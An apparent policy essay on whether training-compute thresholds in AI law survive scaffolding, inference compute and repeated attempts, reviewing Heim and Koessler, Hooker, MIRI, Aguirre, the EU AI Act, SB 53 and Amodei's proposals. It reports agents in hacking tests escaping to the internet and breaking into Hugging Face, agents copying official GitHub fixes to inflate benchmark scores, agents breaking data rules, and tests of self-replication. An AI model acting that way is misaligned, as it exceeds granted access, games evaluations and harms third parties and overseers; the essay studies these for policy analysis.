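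Running a model for longer only partly makes up for less training. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any given number. The gain from extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a benchmark of customer-service conversations. These results make it unlikely that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 just by running for longer, which is Ord's most worrying case. But the data are limited, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

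MIRI's analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which can produce larger gains. A small AlphaCode model that made a million attempts at each problem beat a larger one that made a thousand, even though the larger one had used 100 times as much training compute. This works in programming contests because sample tests filter out most of the wrong answers. Repeated attempts would help much less with a question whose answer nobody can check.

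Reasoning models complicate the idea of a fixed model because developers first train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Given Ord's argument, it matters how much of the improvement comes from this training and how much from the longer reasoning that follows. In the first reasoning models, most of it came from the longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training, and the models then produced reasoning up to about 30 times as long.

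OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, allow a rough comparison between inference compute and reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, reinforcement learning has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Most of the gain thus comes from inference compute, which users pay for each time they run the model. But the original model could not have achieved this gain without the extra training, which made long reasoning productive.

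### From benchmark scores to danger

Almost all of these figures come from programming, mathematics and science questions, so they don't measure how much a scaffold helps somebody break into a network or make a weapon. One study in the 2023 survey came closer by testing four agents on tasks that an AI system might need to complete to copy itself and gather resources. The agents could find a password in a set of files, but none created a Bitcoin wallet. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of what scaffolds would add today.

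Tools can also raise a score without raising skill. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. Scores from such runs overstate how good the agents were at the assigned task, though an agent that gets its result by breaking the rules is also a concern.

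Average scores may also understate danger because someone who wants to do harm can try several times and keep the best result. In the same experiment, choosing the best of three attempts that followed the rules improved the predictions by almost as much as moving to a larger model. Repeated attempts can make up for a good deal of training when failures take few resources and go unnoticed, but not when an attacker is caught after the first failure.

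Access can matter more than any of this. Benaich recounts how OpenAI's agents, during tests of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle its live jobs, and downloaded four private repositories. The attack depended on a network connection, which didn't make the models more intelligent. Liu and Han had to remove network access before they could compare scaffolds fairly. The agents used frontier models, so the attack isn't evidence that a good scaffold would let a much smaller model do the same.

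## Whether limits on training compute can still work

With tools, scaffolds and more running time, a model can outperform a model without them that was trained with several times the compute. How much this matters for the law depends on what happens when a model reaches the training-compute threshold. Current rules mostly require more tests and reports at that point, while the treaties that Miotti and MIRI want would forbid anyone to build the model.

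### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the premises of the scaffolding argument. They put the gain from post-training enhancements at 5 to 20 times, but they still advise regulators to count only the main training run, partly because the known statistical relations between compute and performance describe only that run. Fine-tuning also usually adds only about 1% to total training compute, and 14% in the largest case they know of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and re-measuring its compute each time would burden them heavily while providing very little information.

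A model above the threshold then goes to evaluators, who should test it with fine-tuning and other enhancements applied, since people will use the enhanced version. They should repeat the tests from time to time. The results then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler wouldn't base that decision on compute, because compute only predicts how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to its abilities, which are only a rough guide to harm. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would attach mainly light duties to it, such as notifying the regulator. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment.

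*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It gives more detail on what the threshold leaves out, including prompting methods and inference compute. Developers could move some of their spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute.

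That possibility weakens one of Heim and Koessler's own arguments. They regard thresholds as hard to evade because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model. That holds only if the developer changes nothing else. In the benchmark data from MIRI, a model with a tenth of the training compute could, up to a point, reach the same score by writing about 14 times as many tokens. So evasion is possible, but the model then needs more compute every time someone uses it.

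The argument that a compute threshold works as a filter is convincing for models above the threshold, because somebody will test them. Nobody has to test the models below it, so a scaffold can make one of them dangerous without any regulator knowing. Heim and Koessler's answer is to take enhancements into account when setting the threshold, which means that a filter needs a safety margin just as a ban does. The margin does much less harm with a filter, because a filter set too low causes unnecessary paperwork and testing, while a ban set too low stops useful work. Regulators would still not want to set a filter too low. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but the Institute's article counts more than 200, and none of the smaller general-purpose ones had posed extreme risks.

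No plausible margin covers specialised models. MegaSyn, a system for designing drug molecules, produced tens of thousands of toxic candidates, including some known biochemical agents, in under six hours after its users set it to search for toxic molecules. In fields like this, the compute required may be so small that a threshold is no practical restriction, with or without a scaffold.

### Regulating something other than compute

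Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, and that governments have set thresholds without evidence that danger begins at those levels. Hooker's reasons include the gains from tools, step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts.

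Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger, older ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, beat Falcon 180B from the year before with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24, so Llama still needed only about a fifth of the compute. That reduction came from better training, so a fixed threshold would go out of date even if nobody wrote another scaffold.

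Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of thresholds in law, where they mostly trigger further checks. This reply has some merit, since the two sides agree on most of the facts. Hooker's remedies also still use compute. One combines it with other measures in an index of risk, and another sets a threshold that moves with the field, for example by covering a fixed top share of each year's models. A moving threshold would keep regulators focused on the leading developers, but it would do little about enhancements, because last year's leading model would drop out of the top group while new scaffolds kept making it more capable.

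In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose the bigger change of regulating the company instead of the model. The rules could apply, for instance, to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They give scaffolding as one reason, since the model is the wrong unit to regulate if ability depends on the software around it as well as on its training. Rules for a whole company can cover its scaffolds, inference and private experiments without anyone having to convert these into FLOP.

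American lawmakers have taken up part of this idea. The FRONTIER Act, which two Republican congressmen introduced in July 2026 with some Democratic support, would set duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has moved slowly, and none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

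Regulating companies works well when a rich developer builds an excellent scaffold, but it misses a small group that builds one just as good around somebody else's downloaded model. Such a group, which may spend almost nothing on research, should worry anyone who believes, as Leahy does, that good scaffolding could take a GPT-4-level model to AGI.

### Caps with a margin

A ban on training above some level has a harder job than a filter, because no later test corrects its mistakes. It can still bound capability if regulators allow for the most that enhancements could add. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that danger begins with a model as capable as an unenhanced one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that all enhancements together multiply effective compute by at most 20. Then the cap must be no higher than

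10^26 / 20 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The argument depends on the figure of 20, which has to hold for dangerous tasks and for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. The measured gains range from nothing to well over 20, depending on the test, and don't supply such a figure.

If the multiplier keeps growing, the cap must keep falling. It would have to be 2.5 × 10^24 at a multiplier of 40 and 5 × 10^23 at 200. Better training methods have the same effect. The Institute's article cites estimates that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress would be equivalent to 16 times the compute. Even if scaffolds did not improve, the cap in the example would have to fall from 5 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

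Lowering the cap also makes enforcement harder because more people can afford a run that reaches it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. At those prices, a run at the original cap would cost $3.5 million and a run at the lower cap about $220,000. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would bring the cost of a run at the lower cap down to roughly $80,000 after three years. By then, the authorities would have to monitor anyone who could spend that much, rather than just companies.

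Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a broader cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second. The second limit matters because a training cap alone would let a company run a permitted model on as many chips as it liked.

Aguirre's cap is a very loose limit on scaffolding, however. It equals the output of about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it could generate 500 million tokens per second without exceeding the cap. The cap would stop anyone from running an enormous population of AI agents as one system, but it wouldn't affect a clever scaffold around one model or even a thousand.

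MIRI, by contrast, sets its limits very low. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in Miotti's 2023 treaty. It would separately limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. In the invented example, a cap of 10^24 would leave room for a multiplier of 100.

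The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Of the proposals discussed here, this is the most direct attempt to stop the multiplier in the calculation from growing. If it worked, the cap would not have to keep falling.

It is also the hardest part to enforce. The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so hidden training runs at that scale would be slow. (If the cap had to fall to 3 × 10^23, they would need about seven months, and the monitoring would have to cover smaller clusters.) But the same sixteen chips could in theory generate 80,000 tokens per second with the 100-billion-parameter model, which is plenty for testing scaffolds, and someone could write the scaffolds on a laptop.

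MIRI wants to preserve access to current AI applications, so the treaty's safety also depends on how much more capability people could get out of existing models. Many of these took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. If Leahy is right about GPT-4, a cap on new training would come too late, and only the restrictions on research and use would help.

### What the law counts in late 2026

None of the main laws on compute thresholds adds scaffolds, or the computation that users spend running a model, to the total:

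| Law | Status | Threshold | What goes into the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning before release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, without further detail |

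The EU counts some inference toward a model's training compute. When a developer uses one model to write training texts for another, the computation used to run the first model counts toward the second model's total. The total excludes computation used later, when customers have the model produce long chains of reasoning.

The EU threshold is also only a presumption. A model above 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's autonomy and its access to tools. The Commission can therefore cover a model that scaffolding has made more capable without changing the threshold, provided that officials notice the model.

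Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of that compute, so very few modifications will reach this threshold. A scaffold uses no training compute, so it never reaches the threshold, however much it improves the model's capability.

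California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires developers of models above its computing-power threshold to publish information about them and to report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law counts the computing power used for "other material modifications" toward the threshold. Even if a scaffold counts as such a modification, writing one uses practically no computing power.

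An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer. It treated a large model that someone had changed after training, or combined with other software, as a "derivative" of the original. The law would therefore still have covered a large model inside a scaffold, but adding a scaffold to a model below the threshold would not have brought that model under the law.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first working compute threshold. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above the threshold, along with the results of safety tests and the measures protecting the model from theft. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

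### Amodei's triggers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed different triggers at different times in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he called for outside testers to examine every model "above a threshold of compute" for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a model based on the results. This proposal matches almost exactly the filter approach that Heim and Koessler describe.

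A bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress by October. It set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to a post by the investor David Sacks that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks complained that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, whereas the worry about scaffolds is that a threshold will cover too little. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary companies, and as enhancements improve, increasingly capable models fall below it. Both can happen at once, so Heim and Koessler think it isn't obvious whether thresholds should rise or fall over time.

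*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The triggers for the main duties, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, no longer involve a FLOP count. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin "training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Nobody could use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.

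These capability triggers don't fully answer the scaffolding argument, because they still depend on a *new* model. If a company puts a far better scaffold around last year's model, it hasn't started training anything, and on a plain reading it hasn't deployed a new model either, so neither the risk assessment nor the wait would clearly apply. Anthropic's trial version has the same limitation. As Häggström (2026) quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a 14-day wait follows the training of each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. The evaluators inside the company might do better here, because they would have roughly the access of employees and would probably hear about the scaffold.

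Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports the evaluators and the waiting period but would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research and development. This different kind of compute limit would restrict the experiments that lead to better training methods and, to some extent, better scaffolds, but not finished products. Like MIRI's restrictions on research, it would slow the growth of the multiplier, with the advantage that computation is easier to count than ideas.

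### Selecting models or preventing danger

Heim and Koessler judge a threshold by whether it brings the right models to a regulator's attention early and at low cost. If it misses one, the regulator can lower the number or add a second criterion, such as how many people use the model. Miotti and MIRI want a threshold to stop a dangerous model from ever existing, because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger in time. For them, a single miss might be impossible to correct. If scaffolding makes a model below the threshold dangerous, Heim and Koessler can treat that as a reason to adjust the threshold, but for Miotti and MIRI it may mean that compute thresholds can't do their job. The two sides can therefore agree on every measurement of scaffolding's effects and still disagree about whether compute thresholds work.

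The filter doesn't entirely avoid the harder problem, though, because evaluators can only test a model with the scaffolds they have, and better ones will follow. If the model runs on its developer's computers, evaluators can test it again later and the developer can withdraw it. But nobody can take back a model's parameters once the developer has published them. Before publication, a regulator who relies on tests therefore has to guess how much future enhancements will add to the model's capability, which is the same estimate needed to set a cap.
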